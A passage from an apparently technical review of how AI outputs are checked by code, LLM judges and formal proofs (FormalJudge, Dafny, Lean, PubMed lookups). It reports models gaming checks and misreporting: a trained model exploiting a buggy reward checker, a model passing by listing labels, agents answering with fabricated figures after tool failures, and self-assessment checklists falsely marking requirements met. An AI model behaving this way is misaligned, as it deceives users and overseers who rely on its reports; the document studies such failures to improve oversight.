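None of the tests establishes that a check covers the whole requirement. Suppose a firm's staff write the disclosures and an agent files them. A check that searches for the word "conflict" reads text the agent cannot write, changes its verdict when someone deletes the word, and keeps its verdict under any rewording that leaves the word in. It could pass every test without assessing materiality. Rhodes acknowledges the gap and describes a three-clause obligation whose check covered only one clause, much like a judge that tests only the most prominent requirement. A well-formed check can even reverse a rule. Yu, Kim and Choi's compiler turned an instruction to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills.

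Rhodes first compared each check's verdicts with a reference judge's, but agreement was only a weak sign that code could settle the requirement. Of 173 requirements from the EU AI Act, 43 had checks that always agreed with the judge on held-out cases, and 79.1% of those 43 were codable. But for 16 of them, agreement was easy because the judge had given the same verdict on every case. Among the other 27, 66.7% were codable, compared with 62.2% of all the requirements on which the judge's verdict varied. Agreement showed that the code could reproduce the judge's verdicts, which is also easy when a judge accepts anything on topic.

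### How much work the code takes over

Rhodes reports two main measures of sorting. Precision is the share of the requirements handed to code that really are codable. Coverage is the share of the codable requirements that the method finds.

On regulatory text, unanimous nomination alone assigned 33 of the 231 requirements to code, and 32 of those were codable, a precision of 97.0%. But 153 of the 231 were codable, so it covered only 20.9% of them and left the other 121 to a judge. GPT-4o alone did slightly better, with 97.6% precision and 26.1% coverage. On the agent's rules, however, GPT-4o's precision would have been only about 73%.

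Because the models made the same mistakes, unanimity was also less precise on the agent's rules, where Rhodes compared it with the tested checks. "Judge calls replaced" is the share of the 73 requirements that were assigned to code, correctly or not.

| Method | Handed to code | Judge calls replaced | Wrongly handed over | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous nomination | 41 | 56.2% | 7 | 82.9% |
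| Tested checks | 20 | 27.4% | 3 | 85.0% |

The procedure did not meet Rhodes's goal of beating unanimity's precision while replacing a comparable share of judge calls. It replaced about half as many calls, and one more mistake among the 20 would have lowered its precision to 80%. It rejected five of the seven requirements that the models had wrongly nominated, but it also halved the number of codable requirements found, from 34 to 17. Discarding half of the unanimous nominations at random would have produced almost the same result, with about 17 codable requirements and three or four mistakes.

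The correct answers are uncertain. A language model assigned them for the regulatory text. When one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules instead, the models again disagreed with each other (kappa 0.34 to 0.48), but this time they all leaned towards calling rules judgement. For the agent's rules, Rhodes relied on the grading method listed for each rule and counted the 20 marked "both" as judgement. Counting those as codable would leave only four judgement requirements, so the precision figures depend heavily on that choice. All 73 requirements came from one agent, and the tests used 36 synthetic records.

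The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and today's best models may sort requirements much better. Rhodes added a newer model trained to reason before answering, which classified 92% of the agent's judgement requirements as codable, but it was small, with 14 billion parameters. There is fairly good evidence that these models sorted badly, but only weak evidence that the tests fix the problem.

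A less ambitious design is to let models suggest checks but not decide that an output has passed. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) takes this approach and reports any check it cannot run as "not verified". *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tries a mechanical check whenever the evidence allows one. These checks cover whether an agent called a tool, the order of events, the value the system stored, and whether a file exists and has the right type. A team could start from a similar list and send everything else to a judge. The team would miss some requirements that code could settle, but would be less likely to accidentally use code for one that needs judgement.

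### Sorting the doctor's six requirements

The doctor's specification is short enough to sort by hand. Code can check whether the output is a table, how many entries it has, when each study was published and whether each row gives a number of participants. A judge could check whether the table is about the named drug, because a study may mention a drug without testing it.

Code seems able to check the type requirement, because a study either assigned its patients at random or did not, but the program should look up each study in a source that the model cannot edit. The model wrote the table's last column, so if it had put "Assigned patients by lot" next to study C, a program reading that column would have passed the study.

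One such source is PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical articles. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) explains that PubMed's subject headings generally record what an article discusses, while its publication types record what the article is. An article about how to run trials can have the heading "Clinical Trials as Topic" without being a trial. A program that read the headings would be checking relevance again, so it should look for the publication type "Randomized Controlled Trial".

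If that tag is missing, the program should record "unknown" rather than reject the study. *From Discovery to Verification* (Chen and Gou, 2026) cites estimates that about 5% of articles with the tag are not randomised trials and that about 3% of randomised trials lack it. It also notes that indexing lags behind publication, which matters for a doctor who wants recent studies. These estimates are for human indexers, but the library introduced a new automatic indexer in 2024. Smalheiser and colleagues know of no independent assessment of its accuracy.

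The program cannot rely on PubMed to identify study C as observational either. Of 367,604 articles indexed under "Cohort Studies", a common observational design, only 15,961 also have the publication type "Observational Study". The program can also check a trial registry. ClinicalTrials.gov's *Glossary Terms* (2023) classifies a study's method of assigning participants as either randomised or nonrandomised. If the registry lists study C as observational or nonrandomised, the program can reject it. If neither source settles the question, a judge should read the study's report.

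Neither source proves how a study was run, because the people responsible for a study supply its registry entry, and indexers sometimes take authors' word for the design. But the model that wrote the table can't change either record. It can still influence which record the program reads, because it supplies the title or identifier for the lookup. If it put the identifier of a real randomised trial next to study C, the program would find a randomised-trial tag that belongs to a different study. The program should therefore also confirm that the record's title, year and number of participants match the row.

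## Checking type, format and values with code

Before a program can look up study C or compare its year with 2020, it has to find the table in the model's reply and the right cell in the table. Models add introductions, notes and formatting, and this extra text causes many of the errors in code-based checks.

A structural check in code has four steps:

1. Extract the object that answers the task, such as the table or the final number, and ignore the text around it.
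2. Test its type. If the task asks for a name, a paragraph on how to find the name fails here.
3. Test its values and counts against the specification.
4. Abstain if the program cannot read something it needs.

Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, built a library of such checks for comparing a model's answer with a reference answer. Each check returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". One of them handles plausible explanations given where the task required a short answer. It was based on a case in which a question asked who had created something, and the response described step by step how to look this up, then named the wrong person. The check returns "incorrect" if the response gives no name or the wrong one, however sensible the explanation. It abstains when two names might belong to the same person, because deciding that requires knowledge that isn't in the code.

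To build the library, Zhao and colleagues ran their verifier on 5,000 labelled examples, grouped its recurring errors and had a language model draft a check for each group. They kept a check only if it judged both its target cases and similar-looking counterexamples correctly and caused no new errors on the 5,000 examples. On four benchmarks, the finished library decided 2,665 cases, or 32%, and matched the benchmark's label every time. A language model decided the rest and was right about 90% of the time. The library's record was perfect partly because ambiguous cases went to the model. The researchers also tried a looser set of generic rules, which covered 502 cases and introduced 15 new errors.

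### A program for the doctor's table

Here is a check for five of the doctor's six requirements:

```
tables = every table in the reply
if there is no table:          return REJECT
if there is more than one:     return ABSTAIN

results = [number of rows is 3]
for each row:
    year   = whole number in "Published"
    size   = whole number in "Participants"
    design = look up the study in PubMed, then in a trial registry
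    add to results: year is 2020 or later
    add to results: size is 1 or more
    add to results: design is "randomised"

if any result is FALSE:        return REJECT
if any result is UNKNOWN:      return ABSTAIN
return PASS
```

A result is UNKNOWN when the program cannot read a cell or finds no record that establishes the design. A blank cell under "Participants" counts as FALSE because the sample size is missing. The program checks for FALSE before UNKNOWN, so a table containing a trial from 2015 is marked FALSE even if one of its cells is unreadable. PASS means only that the table meets these five requirements, and a judge still has to confirm that it is about the right drug.

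The doctor's table has three rows, acceptable years and a number of participants in each row, so the verdict depends on study C's record.

Python's standard conversion to a whole number raises an error on "1,180" because of the comma. A program that treated this error as a failed test would reject every table with a number written that way. It would reject the doctor's faulty table for the same reason, since study C has 1,180 participants, so a developer who tried it on that table would think it worked.

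### Right answers in an unexpected form

Researchers have studied this kind of error most closely in mathematics, where answer checkers compare a model's final answer with a known one and often supply the reward in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic rewards, reports that these checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accept, averages 0.86 to 0.93, which gives a false reject rate of 7% to 14%. On general science questions, recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checkers reject 42% to 65% of right answers.

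High precision comes with a low false accept rate here, though it doesn't guarantee one in general. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers are right and a checker accepts 86% of the right ones, or 688. At a precision of 99%, it would also accept about 7 of the 200 wrong answers, a false accept rate of 3.5%.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on models' answers to problems from four mathematical datasets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which closely matched human verdicts on a sample of 1,000. On the hardest dataset, the checkers' recall fell to 0.78. They had trouble with answers such as "180 minutes" when the reference answer was "3 hours". They also rejected a larger share of the correct answers from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder problems that only those models solve. A checker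 that worked well with one model may therefore reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

A language model doing the same check can reject more right answers and accept more wrong ones than code does. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

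Many false rejects have trivial causes. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop, then tested whether four checkers would match each rewrite to its original. Every rejection is therefore a mistake, so nobody has to label the results. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest scores came from two settings of the same software library, which disagreed on about half of the pairs. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejects.

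Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Real answers also don't contain these variants equally often. But the method takes little effort and would suit the doctor's program. A developer could take a good table, add commas to the numbers or put the headings in bold, and see whether the table still passes.

Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. One checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, mostly because it could not parse unreduced fractions and sets, but it accepted every rewrite it did parse. Counting crashes as rejections would make such a checker look too strict on right answers and better at catching wrong ones than it is.

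### Notes and formatting that the model adds

Checkers for instructions such as "do not use the letter j" have a similar problem. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, audited 30 of them and identified 5,733 of their 55,962 reported failures (10.2%) as questionable. Notes that models added about their own work caused 64.9% of the questionable failures. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter j and then add a note saying it had avoided "j". Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on requirements to avoid a letter.

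Formatting caused most of the other errors. Checkers treated the "#" that marks a heading as the first character of the text, or counted the "1." in a numbered list as a sentence. One checker accepted only one solution to each logic puzzle, although 106 of the 189 puzzles had several.

Some of these may not have been mistakes, since a note containing a "j" does break a rule about the whole response. A specification should state which part of the output each requirement covers. If the model had written "I left out two trials from 2018" under a good table, a program that searched the whole reply for any year would have rejected the reply.

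Vasileva had models put the final text between a pair of tags and scored only that text, which deals with about 80% of the questionable failures. This created new extraction errors. Some models quoted the tag instruction in their reasoning, and the program mistook the quoted tag for the real one, which affected more than 7,500 results until Vasileva fixed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its replies, so the checkers scored its other replies with any visible reasoning included.

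Smaller audits also found more false rejects than false accepts. For *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, a person rechecked 100 verdicts and found eight false rejects and no false accepts. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 audited checkers matched human labels exactly after one bug fix, and the other was too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on rebuilding old software with coding agents, lists 28 defects in its checkers, of which 24 made them reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

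Part of this imbalance may come from how people find defects. They investigate false rejects because these look like surprising failures, and they can miss false accepts because these look like successes. The *CAPITU* audit is better evidence because it also rechecked 53 passes and confirmed all of them. But with so few cases, the true share of wrong passes could still be around 5%.

Audits can lead to many repairs. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports changes to 19 of 41 checkers after three rounds. As a precaution, the researchers who rebuilt old software also solved every task by the specification's prescribed method and checked whether the result would pass. The first time they did this, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet.

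### Wrong answers that pass

Code accepts wrong answers when it tests something easier than the requirement. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects answers depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is code or a model. Unit tests, for instance, accept a program if it gives the expected outputs on sample inputs. When researchers increased the number of tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming tasks, 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In another benchmark, models had to work out a logical rule, but only the labels that the rule predicted were checked. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model listed the labels without finding a rule.

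A badly chosen tolerance can have the same effect. One of Xin's checkers accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer. When an answer was off by one, the checker always rejected it if the reference was below 10,000 and always accepted it otherwise. You can't see this threshold from the checker's average false accept rate on these answers, which was 16%. A tolerance makes sense for a measured quantity, but the program should compare a count, such as the number of participants in a trial, exactly.

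Code makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so a model in training can learn to exploit the mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which researchers made a checker wrongly reward responses containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked correctly. False rejects usually do less harm in training, because they withhold a reward without rewarding anything wrong, but they can still distort behaviour. For example, one model learned to answer in Chinese because the checker was rejecting English.

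Some outputs pass because the specification left something out. Vasileva describes a task that asked for seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which passed because the instruction had not said that the sentences must be different. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote seven different sentences and failed because two pairs differed in length by one word.

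A program that has only the result also can't check whether the model followed instructions about how to do the work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that following an instruction to read each file individually leaves no trace in the final text. If the doctor asked the model to read every trial report in full, a program would need a record of the model's actions to check that.

### Valid queries with wrong results

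Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, measured errors in both directions for QueryProof, an agent that turns business questions into database queries. Before a query runs, code checks that the tables and columns exist and that the query combines them only in permitted ways. After it runs, code checks that the query applied the right filters and dates, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible.

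Lee ran these checks on 140 correct queries, and they rejected none. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development (16%) were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in validation (33%). The samples are small, so the difference may be due to chance. These percentages give the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which matters more to someone about to use it than the false accept rate does. They are not false accept rates, because they leave out the wrong answers that the checks caught.

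The checks test the query and its result, but they cannot show that the agent understood the question. Suppose a manager asks for "revenue" and the company defines two kinds. A query for either kind runs without error and returns a plausible number. In a final test on 80 questions, QueryProof answered 24 answerable questions, all correctly. It also answered 13 questions that it should have declined or asked the manager to clarify, and a well-formed query could not make answering them the right response. Lee's scoring guards against a related error by giving the agent credit for a clarifying question only if it mentions something that distinguishes the possible meanings, not merely because it stays on topic.

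The checks before and after the query rely on the same list of definitions, so a mistake in that list can get past both. The doctor's program likewise depends on the records in PubMed and the registry.

### Revising checks from their mistakes

Developers usually write structural checks by hand, but Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, had language models write and revise them. The method needs a set of outputs that someone has already labelled right or wrong, and it works like this:

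1. A model writes several small sets of Python checks. A set normally accepts an output only if every check in it passes.
2. A second prompt has the model extract the values that the checks need, such as the final answer. If it cannot extract a value reliably, it leaves the field empty.
3. The system picks a promising set, runs it on the labelled outputs and draws up to ten false accepts and ten false rejects at random.
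4. A critic reads the code and these mistakes. It identifies the loopholes behind the false accepts and the excessive restrictions behind the false rejects.
5. A model writes up to three revised sets, which may add, remove or change checks.
6. The system scores the revised sets and repeats the process, for 20 rounds in all.

The final sets contained one to six checks. Revision usually raised F1 substantially. When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks, F1 on a test of complex tool use rose from 30.1 to 85.1, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 on an instruction-following test rose from 29.4 to 81.5. But with Claude Haiku 4.5, F1 on programming tasks did not improve.

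These scores are inflated because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the same outputs that guided the revisions and reported the best of several runs. When they tried the finished checks on answers from a different model, Gemini's instruction-following checks still scored 79.5, but GPT-5.4's tool-use checks fell to 49.7, no better than its first draft scored on those answers.

Many checks in the first drafts tested only relevance, by looking for some expected content. Such checks became less common after revision. On competition mathematics, one early set of checks accepted an answer if it found a final number that agreed with the numbers near the end of the response. The revised set compared the final answer with a reference answer and rejected responses that gave several different answers.

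Revision can also introduce new shortcuts. One of the final checks for programming tasks looks for phrases such as "probably" and "let's try". These may well have been common in the failed programs, but no requirement forbids them. For the doctor's table, the critic would see the mistake only if the labelled outputs included tables like the one with study C. Otherwise, nothing would prompt the model to add a check for study design.

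### Code and a judge on the same requirements

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) compared code with a judge on the same requirements. Seven models wrote research plans from 38 briefs, which contained 234 requirements such as a maximum budget or a minimum sample. Code could test 104 of these (44%), though for 14 of the 104 it could test only one clause.

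Kruthof's program does not count a restated limit as evidence, so if a plan only repeats the budget cap, the program finds no value to test. This rule matters because the models' own claims were unreliable. In 229 cases, a judge found that a plan had departed from a requirement listed in its closing checklist. The checklist marked the requirement as met in 223 of those cases and flagged a problem in none.

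The program found a value to test in 2,981 cases that the judge had also assessed. The table gives their agreement by type, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

| Type of requirement | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum or minimum count | 824 | 95.1% | 0.04 |
| Budget limit | 77 | 89.6% | 0.61 |
| Time limit | 787 | 98.0% | 0.11 |
| Limit on a physical quantity | 330 | 94.2% | 0.00 |
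| Numeric range | 698 | 97.9% | 0.00 |
| Exact count | 265 | 95.8% | 0.15 |
| All | 2,981 | 96.3% | 0.16 |

The overall agreement of 96.3% means little because the program flagged only 0.5% of the cases and the judge 3.9%, so they would have agreed on about 95.6% by chance. The figures imply that both flagged the same case only about ten times. Budget limits had the lowest agreement but by far the highest kappa, so the program and the judge did tend to flag the same plans there.

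Some of the disagreement arose because the judge counted plans that "stretched" a requirement as a problem. If only outright violations count, agreement rises to 99.4% and kappa to 0.37. But neither the program nor the judge is a reliable standard for the other. People also assessed 486 requirements and marked 61 as stretched or violated, while the judge marked 26 of the same set. The judge's input included the models' closing checklists, which the people had not seen, so some of the false claims in them may have influenced its verdicts. The program also agreed poorly with people (kappa 0.16 on 172 cases), but the people agreed only moderately with one another (0.46).

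Each of these requirements compares a number with a limit, which is simple to do in code. The harder part is identifying which of the many numbers in a research plan is the total sample and which is a subgroup. The doctor's table is much easier for a program to read because its columns have labels.

### Forcing the form while the model writes

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the output's format in advance. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. In constrained decoding, a program rules out every token that would violate a schema, which is a formal description of the permitted fields and types. The model then generates one of the remaining tokens.

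For the doctor, the schema could require a list of three entries, each with a title, a year, a number of participants and a design. The model could not leave out a field or write "1,180" with a comma where the schema requires a plain number. Another program could turn the list into a table, and the checker could read each value directly.

JSON Schema is the most common language for such descriptions, but tools differ in how much of it they can enforce. Some reject a schema that contains an unsupported rule, while others ignore the rule. A reply can also reach its length limit before the form is complete, so the developer should still check the finished output against the full schema.

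A schema limits what the model can write but does not test whether it is true, so correctly formatted output can still contain wrong values. A schema that is too strict can also cause false values. If the design field permits only "randomised", the model has to write "randomised" next to study C, whatever its design. If the year must be 2020 or later, a trial from 2018 can appear only with a false date. If the list must have three entries and only two suitable trials exist, the model has to find or invent a third. The output then passes every schema check, and the violation is harder to see than in the original table.

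It is safer to let the model report facts that break the specification and have the checker reject the output afterwards. The design field could allow "observational" and "unknown", the year field could accept any year, and the list could have fewer than three entries if the model gave a reason. If the model then wrote "observational" next to study C, the program could reject the table without looking anything up.

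## Translating requirements into formal specifications

The programs that check the doctor's table can be wrong. If every study in the table must be a randomised trial, but a programmer tests only whether the table contains one, the program will pass study C. Formal methods let software check such conditions by mathematical proof, and several groups now use them to oversee AI systems.

### Specifications, solvers and proofs

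A formal specification states a requirement in a language whose expressions each have one exact meaning. The doctor's type requirement could become

for every row r in the table, design(r) = randomised.

Once someone has filled in the designs, checking this condition requires no interpretation. However, an empty table satisfies it because there are no rows to violate it, so the specification also needs the count requirement.

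A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. This work usually uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which handles numbers and text as well as "and", "or" and "not". It returns "satisfiable" with example values, "unsatisfiable" (meaning that no values work), or "unknown". To prove that a statement always holds, one has the solver search for a counterexample, and a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that none exists.

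*LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email address that must have exactly one "@", end with a full stop, and have no full stop after the "@". No such address exists, because the final full stop has to come after the "@". A solver can prove this, but an ordinary program could test addresses forever without settling it. Solvers do not always reach an answer. Chen and colleagues wrote formulas by hand for 340 sets of requirements like these and gave a solver five seconds for each, and it returned "unknown" for 56.

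A machine-checked proof is a complete chain of reasoning in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

Solvers and kernels give guarantees about formulas. They cannot check whether a formula matches what the doctor wanted, and if it doesn't, a valid proof establishes something other than what the doctor requested.

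### FormalJudge and the trip to Paris

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, describe an overseer for agents that works in four steps:

1. **Split the intent.** A language model breaks the user's request, and the safety rules it implies, into small questions that the record of the agent's actions can answer.
2. **Extract the facts.** A program reads structured values such as prices and dates. A language model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the part of the record that each one needs.
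3. **Write the formula.** A model writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and joins them with "and".
4. **Run the solver.** Z3, an SMT solver, works out whether every condition holds for the extracted facts.

In their worked example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if flying, the "hotel must start on arrival day". The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge tests two conditions:

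- budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true;
- dates: if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival, or 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false.

The solver correctly rejects the booking. But if the agent had booked the hotel from 20 March at the same price, the booking would have passed, because 20 March is later than 16 March. The traveller would then have had no room for four nights. The solver would have applied the formula correctly, but the formula only rules out checking in before arrival, and the user asked to check in on the day of arrival.

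The formula also omits Paris, so a flight and a hotel in Lyon would pass. This is the reverse of association-based verification, because the overseer tests the details without checking the subject.

The trip is a toy example, but a more realistic case in the same paper has a similar gap. A user asks an agent to read an email about a $1,000 prize and claim the money. One requirement is that the agent warn the user about signs of a scam. The Dafny code reports a violation only if the agent encouraged the user and gave no warning, so an agent that read the email aloud without comment would pass.

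In logic, a conditional rule such as "if there is a flight, then …" is true whenever there is no flight. If the extraction step overlooked the flight, the date rule would therefore hold even if the dates were wrong.

The method helps catch on-topic violations because it can check topic and content separately. In one test, an agent had to extract inflation figures for the United States and China from a file. The file was about inflation, but its list of regions was empty, and the agent supplied figures anyway. FormalJudge recorded "yes" for whether the file was on topic and "no" for whether it contained the requested information. Its formula classifies that combination as deceptive when the agent answers without disclosing the problem.

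### How much the solver adds

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues compared FormalJudge with ordinary judges on the records of seven agents. Claude Opus 4.5 was the underlying model throughout. The table gives accuracy averaged over the agents.

| Method | Safe behaviour (Agent-SafetyBench) | User's constraints (VitaBench) | Deception (Deceivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 59.9% | 66.2% | 65.4% |
| Judge given structured data | 65.3% | 67.3% | 73.9% |
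| Judge that writes Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge also ranked first for every agent on all three benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it detected deception by an agent ten times that size with over 90% accuracy, presumably because questions such as "Did tools encounter errors?" are easy to answer.

The solver's contribution is less clear. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues argue that Python checks lack the guarantees of a formal proof. But in the trip example every fact is a fixed value, and one line of Python comparing two dates would give the same verdict as Z3. The prepared questions may matter more. For the deception benchmark, FormalJudge had a list of 15 questions and five formulas for different kinds of deception, while the Python judge had to write its own checks from three general instructions. The main comparison doesn't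 include a condition that gives ordinary code the same facts and rules, which would isolate the solver's contribution.

The reference labels further limit what the result shows. According to the main text, they came from a panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), which each judged every record three times and decided by majority. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the panel. If all three models overlooked a hotel booking that started too late, an overseer that caught the error would be marked wrong, and one that missed it would be marked right. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge under test. This overlap may raise the scores of all four methods, so it doesn't explain FormalJudge's lead, but it makes the absolute figures hard to trust.

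The paper's appendices describe the labelling differently. The deception benchmark's labels follow from its design. The researchers broke the agent's tools, and an agent counted as deceptive if it gave a substantive answer without disclosing the failure. One of FormalJudge's five formulas is almost identical to this definition, which may explain part of its 19-point lead over the Python judge.

FormalJudge was wrong about a quarter of the time on the other two benchmarks, even when scored against these labels. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to the language models that split the request and extract the facts.

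### Verified programs with nothing to prove

A verifier can also report success when the specification is missing altogether. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and the verifier checks it. A Dafny program can include an "ensures" clause, which states a property of the output that the verifier must prove. Without one, the verifier still checks other things, such as whether the program will finish, but it proves nothing about whether the answer is right.

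They separate three properties that the word "verified" tends to merge:

- The verifier accepts the program. Running the verifier tests this.
- The proof is tied to a specification. A short program tests this by looking in the ensures clauses for a name that the specification defines.
- The specification captures the requirement. Hidden tests of the program give indirect evidence. A more direct check, called Post2Exe, turns the promise into runnable code and tests whether it accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones.

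Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, so for the list 5, 3, 7 it should return 7. If the specification defines "MaxCorrect" as "the result is at least 0", a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. The verifier accepts this program, and the proof counts as tied to the specification because the postcondition mentions MaxCorrect. Post2Exe would catch the fault by testing 0 as a wrong answer and finding that it satisfies the postcondition.

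Vempaty and colleagues measured the losses on their reproduction of an earlier system and on their own system, which rejects any component whose proof is not tied to a specification. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.7. The percentages are shares of all attempts.

| What survived | Earlier system, Python tasks (HumanEval) | Their own system, Rust tasks (VeriContest) |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 6,870 |
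| Verifier accepted the program | 1,625 (99.1%) | 1,545 (22.5%) |
| Proof tied to a specification | about 31 (1.9%) | 1,545 (22.5%) |
| Program also passed hidden tests | – | 1,316 (19.2%) |
| Specification also passed its checks | – | 535 (7.8%) |

The columns describe different systems and tasks, so one cannot multiply their losses together. In the earlier system, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no ensures clause, probably because the model copied the example in its prompt, which had none. Most of the programs were still right, since 92.6% of attempts passed HumanEval's basic tests. The mistake was reporting 99.1% as though it measured proven correctness.

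In their own system, 229 of the 1,545 fully verified programs (14.8%) failed the hidden tests. On a second set of Rust tasks, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed. Weak specifications may explain these failures, but so may errors in the tests or in translating Dafny into Rust. The last row of the table combines Post2Exe with other checks, including one on what the program may assume about its input, so weak postconditions may not account for all 781 programs lost there.

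The check for a tied proof is itself fairly superficial. It searches for a name, much as a program might search a disclosure for the word "conflict", so it accepts a named condition that is always true and rejects a good promise that the model wrote out in full without naming anything. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge both problems and ask developers to report at least one of the two further properties alongside the verifier's acceptance rate.

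### Proofs of a neighbouring theorem

Mathematicians face the same question when a language model supplies a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, examines the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw that the code concerned Lech's conjecture and that Lean accepted it could easily conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture.

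The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, shows how to rule this out. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. The communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the Lean code proved exactly that. Several independent checkers then confirmed the proof. People had to judge the meaning of only the statement and its underlying definitions, which someone other than the prover had written.

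Most statements have no vetted version in a library. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that Lean's kernel has checked the proofs but that people still need to check whether the statements are faithful.

Whether a formalization is faithful depends on the requirement. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes proving a correctly stated theorem from faithfully translating a written argument. It reports that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof in OpenAI's paper. If the requirement is only that the theorem be true, a different valid proof of the same statement meets it, but Lean's acceptance of that proof does not show that the written argument is sound.

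Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no algorithm can do it for every text. A person can still notice that "on arrival day" means "=".

### Testing the formula against the requirement

The cheapest remedy is to try the formula on cases whose answers are already known, including cases that should fail. For the trip, three bookings would do:

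| Check-in, with arrival on 16 March | What the user wants | Verdict of "check-in ≥ arrival" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Reject | Reject |
| 16 March | Accept | Accept |
| 17 March | Reject | Accept |

The last row exposes the error. The doctor's table with study C would also expose the error in a formula that required only one randomised trial. Someone has to think of these cases and label them correctly, and they reveal only the gaps they test.

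When a requirement is simple, passing a few test cases can be good evidence that a formal specification is correct. Chen and colleagues wrote five strings that met each of their text requirements and five that broke it, then tested checkers written by four language models. They also compared the models' formulas with their own handwritten ones, using a solver that searches for any string on which the two disagree. The share of formulas that classified all ten strings correctly was close to the share that the solver proved equivalent to the handwritten ones, so most formulas that passed were right.

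The same experiment gives a reason to use ordinary code instead of a formal language where code is enough. Three of the four models wrote Python checks that always passed the test on the ten strings, and checks from the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, passed at least 98% of the time. When the models handled one requirement at a time, solver formulas from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed a little over 75% of the time, and Llama's passed less than 20% of the time. These models are from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better at both tasks.

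Another remedy is to have a model compare each formula with the original wording. *SATIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that matches patients to clinical trials. The system turns each trial's eligibility rules into formulas, one rule at a time. After the solver accepts a formula, a language model checks whether the formula preserves the rule's meaning. The model looks for reversed conditions and lost qualifiers, as when a rule about steroid-induced osteonecrosis of the jaw becomes a rule about osteonecrosis in general.

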